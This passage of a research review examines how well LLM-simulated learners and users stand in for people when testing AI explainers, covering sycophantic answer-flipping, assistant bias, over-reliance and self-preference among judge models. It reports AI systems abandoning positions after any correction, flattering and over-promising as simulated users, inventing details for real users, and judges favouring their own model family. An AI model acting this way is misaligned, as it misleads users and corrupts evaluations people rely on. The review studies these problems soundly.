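Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested for a closely related effect. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher might explain how to borrow from the tens (targeted feedback), address some other misconception (misaligned feedback), or simply say the answer is wrong (generic feedback). If the pupil really holds the misconception, the targeted feedback should help much more than the other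 two. Do and colleagues measured this with the Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − ½ (F_M + F_G)

The three F values show how often the simulator switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near zero means the content of the feedback hardly matters. The table shows results for three of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

| | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
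|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

When the largest model played the pupil, telling it only that it was wrong worked almost as well as explaining its mistake. A researcher who used this simulator to compare a good tutor with one that misdiagnosed every pupil would find almost no difference.

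The prompts gave the simulator the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which may have made it harder to stay in role. In a further test, the models first explained their wrong answer. Several, particularly the stronger ones, gave explanations that fitted the misconception well but still dropped the misconception after any kind of correction. A bigger weakness is that no real pupils took part. Some children would surely find their mistake once told their answer was wrong, so the right score for a simulator is probably below 1, but nobody has measured how far below.

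### Models that won't answer "don't know"

Some simulators also fail to admit ignorance when they should. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, an AI system asks users about a website they want built, and users can reply that they don't know or don't care. The researchers report that GPT-5 and a Claude model would not give either answer when playing non-experts, so they used DeepSeek R1 for most of their experiments. They give no figures for this, and newer models may behave differently. This matters when testing explainers because "I don't know" often prompts a good explainer to go back a step. If the simulator never gives such replies, the test won't penalize an explainer that handles them badly.

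Overall agreement with people can hide the problem, because it does not show how often the model says "don't know" when a person does. A model fine-tuned to play the user agreed with the human annotators 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 72.2 per cent between the annotators. The two simulators differ by no more than about eight of the 272 cases.

### Controls for prior knowledge

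The simplest control is to give the same simulator the same test without an explanation and subtract that score. This removes most of the inflation in the simulator's score, but it can still shrink the difference between two explainers. Suppose explainer A helps with half of the questions an explainee couldn't answer before, and B with 30 per cent of them. A person who starts at 40 per cent gains 30 points from A and 18 from B, a difference of 12. A simulator that starts at 80 per cent gains 10 and 6, a difference of 4. A still ranks above B, but the researcher would need roughly four times as many test answers to detect the difference. If B is better at explaining the few cases that the simulator finds hard, the ranking could reverse.

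For an interactive system, the baseline should also be a conversation, because the simulator can slip out of its role during one. The researcher could use an explainer that chats at similar length and in a similar tone but has no access to the credit model. Any gain the simulator makes after talking to this explainer must come from its own knowledge, a change in how well it plays the role, or taking the test again.

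Irrelevant and false explanations test whether the simulated applicant uses an explanation's content. An irrelevant one could accurately explain another bank's model, the equivalent of Do and colleagues' misaligned feedback in tutoring. A false one might claim that this bank ignores the age of an applicant's cards. If the simulated applicant predicts the same decisions after the true and false versions, it probably isn't using either. If its predictions change in the direction of the false claim, it is at least using what it reads, although a real applicant might be more or less trusting.

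Researchers can go further and invent the rule to be explained, which makes prior knowledge useless. Kenny and colleagues replaced the formula for blood alcohol with a made-up rule about unnamed variables. A researcher could also train a credit model to follow an odd rule, such as refusing applicants who have two savings accounts, and include many test cases that depend on it. But real applicants know something about credit too. A test that makes everyone's background knowledge useless can show whether an explainer conveys new facts, but it may not show which explainer would help people with ordinary beliefs, some of them wrong.

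### Can the simulator know less?

A weaker model may have real gaps in its knowledge. Shi and colleagues' simulated student, for example, got fewer than half of the exam questions right unaided. But weaker models are also worse at using explanations and staying in role. In the 2026 simulatability study, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with explanations than without them. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) told models they had learned seven concepts but not an eighth, then asked indirect trap questions about the eighth. Qwen3 8B had a leakage ratio of 0.51, while stronger models leaked less.

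Stronger models generally kept to their profiles better in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, but in Do and colleagues' experiments they were more likely to correct themselves whatever the feedback. This may be because the simulated pupils in the first study had explicit profiles to follow, and capable models are good at following instructions, while Do and colleagues' models had only a wrong answer to defend. More reasoning didn't help in either study once the model was in a conversation or had received feedback. When GPT-5.5 had the earlier conversation, it broke its profile more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

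Yuan and colleagues propose that researchers state what a simulated learner knows, which strategies it can use, what causes its errors and how any of this changes with teaching. They define five levels, starting with E0, where the researcher specifies none of this, as when a prompt says only to act like a novice. E1 fixes the learner's knowledge for the whole session, and E2 updates it on an outside schedule, such as the position in a course. At E3, a stable set of misconceptions or partial methods causes the errors, and at E4 the researcher has fitted the learner's knowledge and the way it changes to data from real people. A test of learning from explanations needs some rule for how knowledge changes, so E1 would not be enough. These levels make studies easier to compare, but the model may still ignore the stated limits unless something enforces them.

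Training can help with that. Do and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, on examples of pupils who changed their minds only after relevant feedback. This raised its Selective Flip Score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a second set. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples, so the model learned how the researchers thought pupils should respond, which may differ from how real pupils respond. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. It does not establish how closely the simulator matches what that learner would do after receiving guidance, which matters most for testing an explainer.

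*HACHIMI-II* (2026) drops the role-play and asks the model to predict what a particular learner will do next. Knowing the correct solution then helps the model work out where the learner will depart from it. This approach matched real learners more closely than the alternatives on all five datasets in the study. For the loan applicant, the researcher would ask the model which decisions a person with her beliefs would predict after reading the conversation. The researcher would still need answers from real applicants to check the model's answers.

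## Do simulated explainees behave like real ones during the conversation?

Simulated explainees mostly don't behave like real ones. Real people tend to write short messages and give little feedback, and they sometimes follow advice they should have rejected. Simulated users tend to write at length, thank the system and promise to do what it suggests. Giving a simulated user exactly the right gaps in knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it could still respond much more patiently than a real person.

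### How people used a loan-decision assistant

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person made ten decisions twice, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

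The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation, each from a different chatbot. The first chatbot used buttons and menus. The second also used them, but it steered people back to the features they had said mattered most to their own decision. The third used GPT-4 and let people type any question.

Because participants first decided alone, He and colleagues could measure over-reliance directly. They counted how often participants who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

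| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Button chatbot with steering | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

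All four ways of explaining the AI significantly increased over-reliance, and the GPT-4 chatbot increased it significantly more than the dashboard did. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and none of them was as accurate as the AI alone. The first row is only a rough measure of over-reliance because the AI was right 70 per cent of the time, so each participant saw only about three wrong predictions.

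The tests give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation can improve understanding and trust. People rated their understanding about the same whether they used the dashboard or either of the two button chatbots. Explanations made the AI seem more understandable and predictable, but the chatbots did no better than the dashboard. He and colleagues also compared the features each participant considered most important with those that had most influenced the AI. On this more objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

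He and colleagues suggest that the cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. A fluent explanation could make the AI's reasoning seem sound and make people less likely to check it. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt they understood more or trusted the AI more tended to over-rely on it more.

But the study didn't measure the illusion itself, and one result fits it poorly. The GPT-4 group over-relied the most but tended to trust the AI slightly less than the other groups with explanations, though the difference in trust wasn't significant. Some of them may have over-relied because they were tired after an hour on ten loan decisions.

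Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI's help. Fixed explanations written by a language model raised their agreement with correct predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. With these explanations, people also recovered from 47.5 per cent of wrong predictions, up from 27.5 per cent. People may find it easier to spot a bad argument about a logic question than a bad reason for refusing a loan.

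### The same explanation can teach one person and only reassure another

People may also barely use a conversational explainer. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model made visible mistakes, such as expecting more rentals in high winds. Some participants could question a chatbot about the model, while the rest had a written page of questions and answers. Everyone then made new predictions and answered questions about the model without the chatbot or the page.

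The chatbot group got 50 per cent of the questions about the model right, compared with 47 per cent for the written-page group. The chatbot group identified 34 per cent of the model's weak spots, compared with 31 per cent, and its predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals, compared with 98. None of these differences was significant. Both groups predicted more accurately than the model, which was off by 121.

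Kruschel and colleagues report that participants made only modest use of either kind of help, which may explain the result. They don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but 42 people are too few to rule out a ten-point difference in understanding. The large improvement that Nguyen and colleagues found is compatible with this result, because their participants could still consult the system as they answered.

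*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 chats in which 152 people discussed political issues in the United States or India with a chatbot acting as a tutor. People's messages were about 12 words long and the chatbot's about 71. Before and after the chat, each person took the same knowledge test and rated their confidence.

People gained more confidence, but not more knowledge, when explanations made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies. The only significant link between explanation and knowledge was an indirect, negative one through cognitive engagement, which the researchers measured by counting words that suggest reasoning or uncertainty. The paper's summary, however, makes this link sound helpful.

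Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge only among people whose messages showed more reflection and among people with high political efficacy, meaning that they felt able to understand and take part in politics. These are associations, so we can't tell whether engagement caused the learning.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern in problem-solving. People who put their reasoning into words while working with an AI tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). This may be because more able people are more likely to think aloud. Explanations may also discourage questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more reliant on a language model's answers and less willing to follow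 them up.

A realistic set of simulated explainees would have to include some that think aloud, some that just want the answer, and some that stop asking questions.

### How simulated users differ

The most detailed comparison of how simulated and real users converse is from planning tasks, not explanation. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had people and language models ask an AI assistant for help choosing gifts, planning trips, planning meals or learning a skill. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users with 85 profiles. Each profile described nine attributes, including age, personality, occupation and spending habits. GPT-4o classified most aspects of the conversations, and its classifications matched human checks at least 89 per cent of the time.

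| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (roughly, word pieces) per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| Polite | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Gave no feedback on the replies | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Own rating of how practical the advice was (0 to 2) | 1.57 | 2.00 |

The simulated users were also very similar to one another. Real users did not always give feedback, and when they did, it was occasionally negative. Their mix of formal and casual language changed with the task. They were also more likely to ask for specifics, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, which often led the assistant to make things up. Assistants therefore gave more false information to real users than to simulated ones.

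Most conversations with both real and simulated users began with a broad plan and then went into detail, although simulated users often skipped the detail when choosing gifts.

The human users covered 79 tasks and talked to assistants from several developers, while the simulated users covered 22 tasks and talked only to GPT models. These differences could account for some of the gap in turns or false information, but they are unlikely to explain why the simulated users were almost always polite and the human users almost never were. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users were too cooperative in customer service.

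### The pull of the assistant's role

Researchers often blame this behaviour on assistant bias, the tendency of a model trained as a helpful assistant to stay helpful when it plays someone else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. If activations differ consistently between two roles, the difference gives a direction that researchers can measure and change.

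To find it, Jeong and colleagues took 720 real chatbot conversations, spread evenly over 24 types. They had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They dropped reflections that didn't fit the role and averaged the differences between the rest:

user role vector = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

Here h_user and h_assistant are the activations at the start of the two reflections. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out, leaving the difference between the roles. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers tested, including accommodating and cooperative, pointed away from the user's role, though not strongly.

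Adding this vector to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering, made its messages more like a user's. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model listed what the assistant should do at each stage, while the steered model just asked for help. At the point in the model where steering had the most effect, the average score for brevity, informality and not revealing everything at once rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to about 1.

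The vector also gave some evidence that simulators drift from the user's role. In 100 longer conversations, their activations pointed less and less towards that role as the turns went by, whichever of four prompts they had received. Jeong and colleagues didn't check whether the messages in those conversations also became less realistic. In a separate set of maths-tutoring conversations, simulators with more user-like activations wrote more realistic messages, but the correlation was moderate (0.43, or 0.31 after allowing for message length).

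The tutoring test used Dou and colleagues' human conversations. Steering raised the simulator's overall similarity to real users only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of that gain was in writing style rather than in how the simulator interacted with the tutor. The next table helps explain why by showing the percentage of messages with each of four signs of a struggling learner.

| | Real users | Simulator | Simulator with the strongest steering |
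|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| Mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Clarification question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Without steering, the simulator asked twice as many clarification questions as people did but rarely showed a misunderstanding. Strong steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it also produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. Simulated students also seldom make the errors that real students make, so getting the number of mistakes right wouldn't make the mistakes themselves realistic.

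Steering was no better at reproducing when people give up. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations and asked after every turn whether the user would now leave. With steering, the model predicted that the user would leave in 67 per cent of the conversations, up from 48 per cent, but it never picked the right turn more than 6 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, without steering, predicted that the user would leave in only 26 per cent of the conversations.

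These results come mainly from one small model, and language models did most of the scoring. The results support the idea that assistant bias has a measurable basis inside the model, but they don't yet show how to remove it.

### What a patient listener hides

Suppose the woman who was refused a loan receives three paragraphs about her credit history, loses the thread and types "ok". A good explainer would notice that this reply doesn't show whether she understood, and might ask what she plans to do about the old card, while a poor one would take it as a sign of understanding and go on to the next topic. A simulated applicant would probably thank the explainer, restate the main points and ask a sensible question. Neither explainer would then have to deal with an ambiguous reply, so the test would not reveal this difference between them.

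Tests with simulated users also overrate long explanations. A real applicant might skim them or close the window, but a simulator processes every word and keeps replying, so an explainer that people would abandon after two turns can still get a good score for its sixth. Kruschel and colleagues' participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn cash bonuses, yet they made only modest use of the help, whether it came from a chatbot or a written page. A simulation that starts with the user already asking questions doesn't capture this low use.

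False confidence is even harder to detect. If nearly every simulated user promises to follow the advice, researchers can't tell from those promises whether the explanation persuaded anyone, or whether it should have. The ratings have the same weakness, since Wang and colleagues' simulated users gave an average of 1.997 out of 2 for practicality, which leaves almost no room for a better assistant to score higher.

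A test after the conversation can reveal some of this, but only if the listener can finish the conversation confident and wrong. Averages over similar listeners would also hide results like that of Furniturewala and colleagues, who found that longer conversations were associated with more learning for some people but not for others.

### Can a simulator be misled as people are?

A simulator that agrees with everything would over-rely on every explainer, so it could not show which explanations make over-reliance worse. In He and colleagues' study, people kept their own right answers 57 per cent of the time without explanations and only 11 per cent of the time with the GPT-4 chatbot. A simulator that always gave in would keep none in either group, and the comparison would show no harm from the explanations.

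The closest evidence concerns reliance in general. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated an earlier study, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and the first few words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on the answer, averaged over five subjects.

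| The AI sounded | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Fairly sure | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | 0% | 77% |

Like people, Mistral and Qwen relied on the AI more when it sounded more certain, but they relied on confident answers much less than people did. Phi usually relied on the AI even when its answers expressed uncertainty. Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, Mistral's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Mistral also poorly reproduced differences between subjects, such as people's greater reliance on answers about maths than about law. Its average error on these differences was 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points.

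The experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody saw whether the AI's answer was right. It tested single decisions with no conversation and included none of the strongest current models. Wang and Hu also had to guess which level of certainty the original study had paired with each question, and AI research agents did a substantial part of the work. Still, the scepticism of Mistral and Qwen suggests that a simulator may be agreeable in conversation yet rely on an AI less than people do when making a decision.

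To test for the illusion of understanding, a researcher would ask simulated explainees how well they understood the AI, test them on it, and check whether the gap between their ratings and their scores varied between explainers as it does in people. Confidence may be a weak point, since the models in Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' drink-driving study reproduced people's confidence less well than people's predictions or helpfulness ratings.

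### How much do profiles and fine-tuning help?

Detailed profiles helped much more than steering in Jeong and colleagues' tutoring test. With a profile and an instruction about message length, Qwen's similarity to real users rose from 2.61 to 3.50 out of 5, GPT-5.4's from 2.75 to 3.59, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 3.05 to 3.73. Each gain closed a little over a third of the distance to a perfect score. The true gap is probably smaller, because two real people wouldn't score 5 against each other. But these profiles, like Dou and colleagues', came from the same conversations the simulator was trying to match. Combining profiles with strong steering made the match worse, apparently because the general idea of a user overrode the details of the individual.

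Broader profiles seem to have less effect on manner. Wang and colleagues' simulated users had a personality, an occupation and hobbies, and were still polite in 99.8 per cent of conversations. In Wang and Hu's experiment, giving Phi a range of user descriptions, including how often the person checks answers, brought its reliance closer to the human level, cutting the average error from 38 to 20 points. But it also increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10 to 17 points.

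Fine-tuning on real conversations has improved particular behaviours more, such as stopping at the right time (Naous and colleagues' model) and making the same kind of move as a pupil (Scarlatos and colleagues' model). These improvements don't always carry over to a new task. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, Naous and colleagues' model was less realistic overall than GPT-4o.

The training data also limits what a simulator can learn about false confidence. As Furniturewala and colleagues point out, the large public collections of chatbot conversations don't record what users knew or how confident they felt before and after each conversation. A model trained on them can learn that people often reply "ok" and leave, but not which of those people had misunderstood.

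## What happens when the simulator shares the explainer's biases?

When the explainer and the simulated explainee are both language models, they may share mistakes and preferences that people don't have. The simulation can then favour the explainer that most resembles the simulator, sometimes enough to rank the worse explainer first. Researchers have measured this favouritism in judge models, and it is typically a few percentage points. Nobody appears to have measured it with simulated users who receive explanations of an AI model, so the evidence comes from studies of judge models, tutoring, surveys and ordinary chat.

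The problem arises easily because researchers often use related models for several roles. The same model, or a closely related one, may play the student, supply the score that the tutor learns to raise, and judge the conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, calls this "simulator-judge circularity". *StudentSim* notes that when researchers train a tutor with a prompted language model as the student, the same model is typically also the judge.

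### How a related simulator reverses a ranking

Suppose people predict 60 per cent of a credit model's decisions correctly after talking to explainer A, and 66 per cent after talking to explainer B. The table adds two hypothetical simulators, one built on a model from A's family and one unrelated to either explainer.

| | With A | With B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Simulator related to A | 80 | 76 | −4 |
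| Unrelated simulator with a constant error | 70 | 76 | 6 |

The related simulator scores 20 points too high with A and 10 points too high with B. That 10-point difference is larger than B's six-point lead among people, so the order-preservation condition fails and A comes out ahead. The unrelated simulator scores 10 points too high with both, so its error cancels when A and B are compared.

Averaging the two simulators' scores gives 75 for A and 76 for B, so B wins. Adding a second simulator from A's family, with the same scores as the first, raises A's average to 76.7 and puts A ahead. The result depends on how many simulators from A's family the researcher includes. The disagreement between the simulators is a useful warning, but without human results she can't tell which one is more accurate.

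The risk is probably smaller when the explainers being compared run on the same model, as in Fichtel and colleagues' comparison of two prompts for Llama 3.1, because any simulator is then equally related to both.

A simulator can favour a related explainer by three routes: common false beliefs, common phrasing and common preferences.

### Common false beliefs

Suppose the explainer tells the woman who was refused a loan that checking her own credit score counted against her, although this bank's model ignores such checks. A simulator built on the same language model may make the same error and accept the explanation. A real applicant who checks her score every week might ask why those checks had never counted against her before.

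A prediction test based on the credit model's real decisions doesn't fully solve the problem of shared biases. Suppose ten test cases depend on a point that the explainer and the simulator both get wrong. Real applicants predict six cases correctly before the conversation and only three afterwards, because the explainer has misled them. The simulator predicts three correctly both times, so the simulated learning gain is zero even though the explanation made real applicants' predictions worse.

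Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time. Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since people also find some wrong options more tempting than others.

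In a set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Coming from a different company is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is independent of the explainer.

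The same researchers also used models as judges, and each judge marked other models' answers against its own. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. An explainer that correctly contradicts a popular belief about credit could lose marks in the same way.

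Adding more judges helps less than we might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. If every pair has that correlation, the ten are worth about as much as this many independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels.

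### Common phrasing

A true explanation can also be worded in a way that suits models better than people. Explainer A might write that "utilisation is the binding factor, conditional on account tenure". A simulated applicant can use that sentence straight away, but a real applicant may not know that utilisation is the share of her credit limit she is using, or that tenure means the age of her accounts.

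Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a gap of this kind between models and people. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on four kinds of written reasoning for questions about dates. The first was the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries and explanations of R1's reasoning. The fourth was correct reasoning generated by an algorithm.

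Training on R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. But when 100 people rated the versions, 25 for each, they found R1's raw reasoning the hardest to follow. It scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether they understood the reasoning, while the summaries scored 4.55. Its mental demand was rated 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries. The algorithm's reasoning was the easiest on most measures but among the least useful for training. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), from the same group, reports the same mismatch on the same kind of task.

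This evidence is indirect because training a model on thousands of examples is very different from giving it one explanation in a conversation, and nobody tested whether the people could answer questions afterwards. R1 comes from a different developer than the Llama and Qwen models. If most language models can handle text that tires people, choosing a simulator from another family won't remove the problem.

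Text is more predictable to a language model when a model from the same family wrote it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judge models from four families read answers written by models from all four. A judge assigned a typical word piece a probability of about 0.50 when the text came from its own family and 0.25 when it came from another. The difference shows that models from one family share habits of wording, though predictable text isn't necessarily easier to learn from.

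### Common preferences

A simulator may also give higher ratings to text from its own model family. If the simulated applicant in the loan study rates its satisfaction, an explainer from the same family could score half a point higher because its tone and layout are familiar, regardless of what the applicant learned.

A model family's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure, because those answers may deserve high ratings. In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average score of 79.94 and other answers 70.94. Two DeepSeek models showed a gap of only 0.85, which wasn't significant. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's answers may have scored higher partly because they were better.

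Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing judges instead of answers. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models. Every judge family compared every pair of answer families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge rated its own answers. They tested whether, for example, Qwen's answers won more often with a Qwen judge than with the other three judges. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting half a win when a judge's choice changed with the order.

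| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family. The more obvious method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. Adjusting for two human annotators' preferences didn't reduce the effect, but adjusting for how predictable the text was reduced it by 61 per cent. This fits the idea that familiar wording explains much of the preference, but doesn't prove it.

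Other models may behave differently. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also adjusted for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also showed the smallest effect in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

Some self-preference depends on what a model's prompt says it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90 per cent of its choices. Through the API, where the prompt didn't identify the model, the figure was 51 per cent. The figure rose to 91 per cent when the researchers told the model it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1 per cent when they told it that it was Claude.

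A simulator whose prompt describes a loan applicant may therefore show little of this name-based preference, although the experiments didn't test that. Matching words to names is also much simpler than rating an explanation. Still, leaving the explainer's name out of the simulator's prompt has no drawback. A preference for familiar wording could remain, because it doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the text.

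### Six simulators that were wrong together

All three routes can produce errors that simulators share. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error several simulators have in common, and whether disagreement between them can reveal the errors they don't share. It used survey answers, not explanation dialogues. Six models from four families (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Mistral models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next 80B) answered 60 questions from international opinion surveys, playing randomly chosen people from 12 countries.

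Here a level is the share of people in one country who choose a particular answer, and a contrast is the difference in that share between two countries. Zerhoudi averaged the six simulators' estimates and counted an average as invalid if it was clearly more than ten percentage points from the real survey result, or as unresolved if the samples were too small to tell.

The analysis divides each simulator's error into three parts:

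error = a + p + m

The first part, a, is the same for all six simulators and all 12 countries. For example, every model might overstate support for a policy by 15 points everywhere. The second, p, is the same for all the simulators but varies between countries. The third, m, is specific to one simulator. Together, a and p made up 58 per cent of the variance in the errors, and 65 per cent of that shared variance was constant across countries.

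| Part of the error | Share of error variance | Cancels between countries? | Causes disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, same in every country (a) | about 38% | Yes | No |
| Shared, varies by country (p) | about 21% | No | No |
| Specific to one simulator (m) | about 42% | Not reliably | Yes |

Disagreement among the simulators was a better warning of invalid estimates for contrasts than for levels. The AUC, which is the chance that the simulators disagreed more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one, was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A level can be badly wrong while all six simulators agree, because they share an error that is constant across countries. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes that error, and more of the remaining error shows up as disagreement.

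Contrasts were still often wrong, with an average error of 16.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for levels. A simulator's answers can also be consistent across repeated runs and still differ from people's. In a separate analysis of questions with ordered answers, Gemma's results varied least from run to run but were the furthest from people's.

Zerhoudi then tested whether human results from some countries could correct the simulation elsewhere. For each answer to each question, he estimated the constant error as the average error in seven countries. Subtracting this estimate from the simulated levels in the other five countries reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points, while subtracting estimates from other questions raised it to 24.6 points. The matching estimates left the AUC almost unchanged, as we would expect if they removed an error that disagreement couldn't detect.

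The study also proposes a referral rule, under which researchers send the contrasts with the most disagreement to people and keep the simulated results for the rest. Referring 20 per cent of the contrasts lowered the share of invalid ones from 63.7 to 54.8 per cent, counting only those the samples could resolve. Of all the contrasts kept, the samples confirmed 24 per cent as accurate enough, contradicted 25 per cent and left 51 per cent unresolved. The rule can help a researcher decide what to check first, but it doesn't make the remaining results safe to use. The human answers came from existing surveys, so the rule hasn't yet been used to predict the outcome of a new study.

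### Why two explainers aren't like two countries

The constant error cancels between France and Japan because the same model answers the same question about both, and it is not related to either country. When one explainer uses a model related to the simulator, the simulator's bias raises only that explainer's score, so subtracting one score from the other does not remove the bias.

Disagreement between simulators can reveal the favouritism only if some of them don't share it. If only one of six is related to explainer A, its high score for A will stand out. If all six are related to A, or all find A's phrasing unusually easy, they will agree on the wrong contrast. This shared bias is the p part of the error, which neither cancels nor causes disagreement.

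Zerhoudi warns that researchers must test whether a simulator's bias is similar across interactive systems. A small additional analysis used dialogues in which people were persuaded to donate to charity and decided whether to do so. All the simulators overstated engagement, though they estimated differences in engagement with smaller errors than levels of engagement. The overstatement was so uniform that the analysis couldn't test whether disagreement among simulators predicts errors.

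Besides favouritism, task difficulty may also cause errors to differ between explainers. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents carried out tasks for simulated and real users. On the hardest tasks, which the agents never completed with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real users in the United States. On moderate tasks, their success rate was 60 per cent with simulated users but only 39.0 per cent with real ones. Some of that gap may be chance, because selecting tasks for their extreme simulated results exaggerates the difference. If the pattern also holds for explanations, a simulation would undervalue an explainer that is especially good with difficult cases.

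### PRISM-X: GPT-4o judges four versions of Llama

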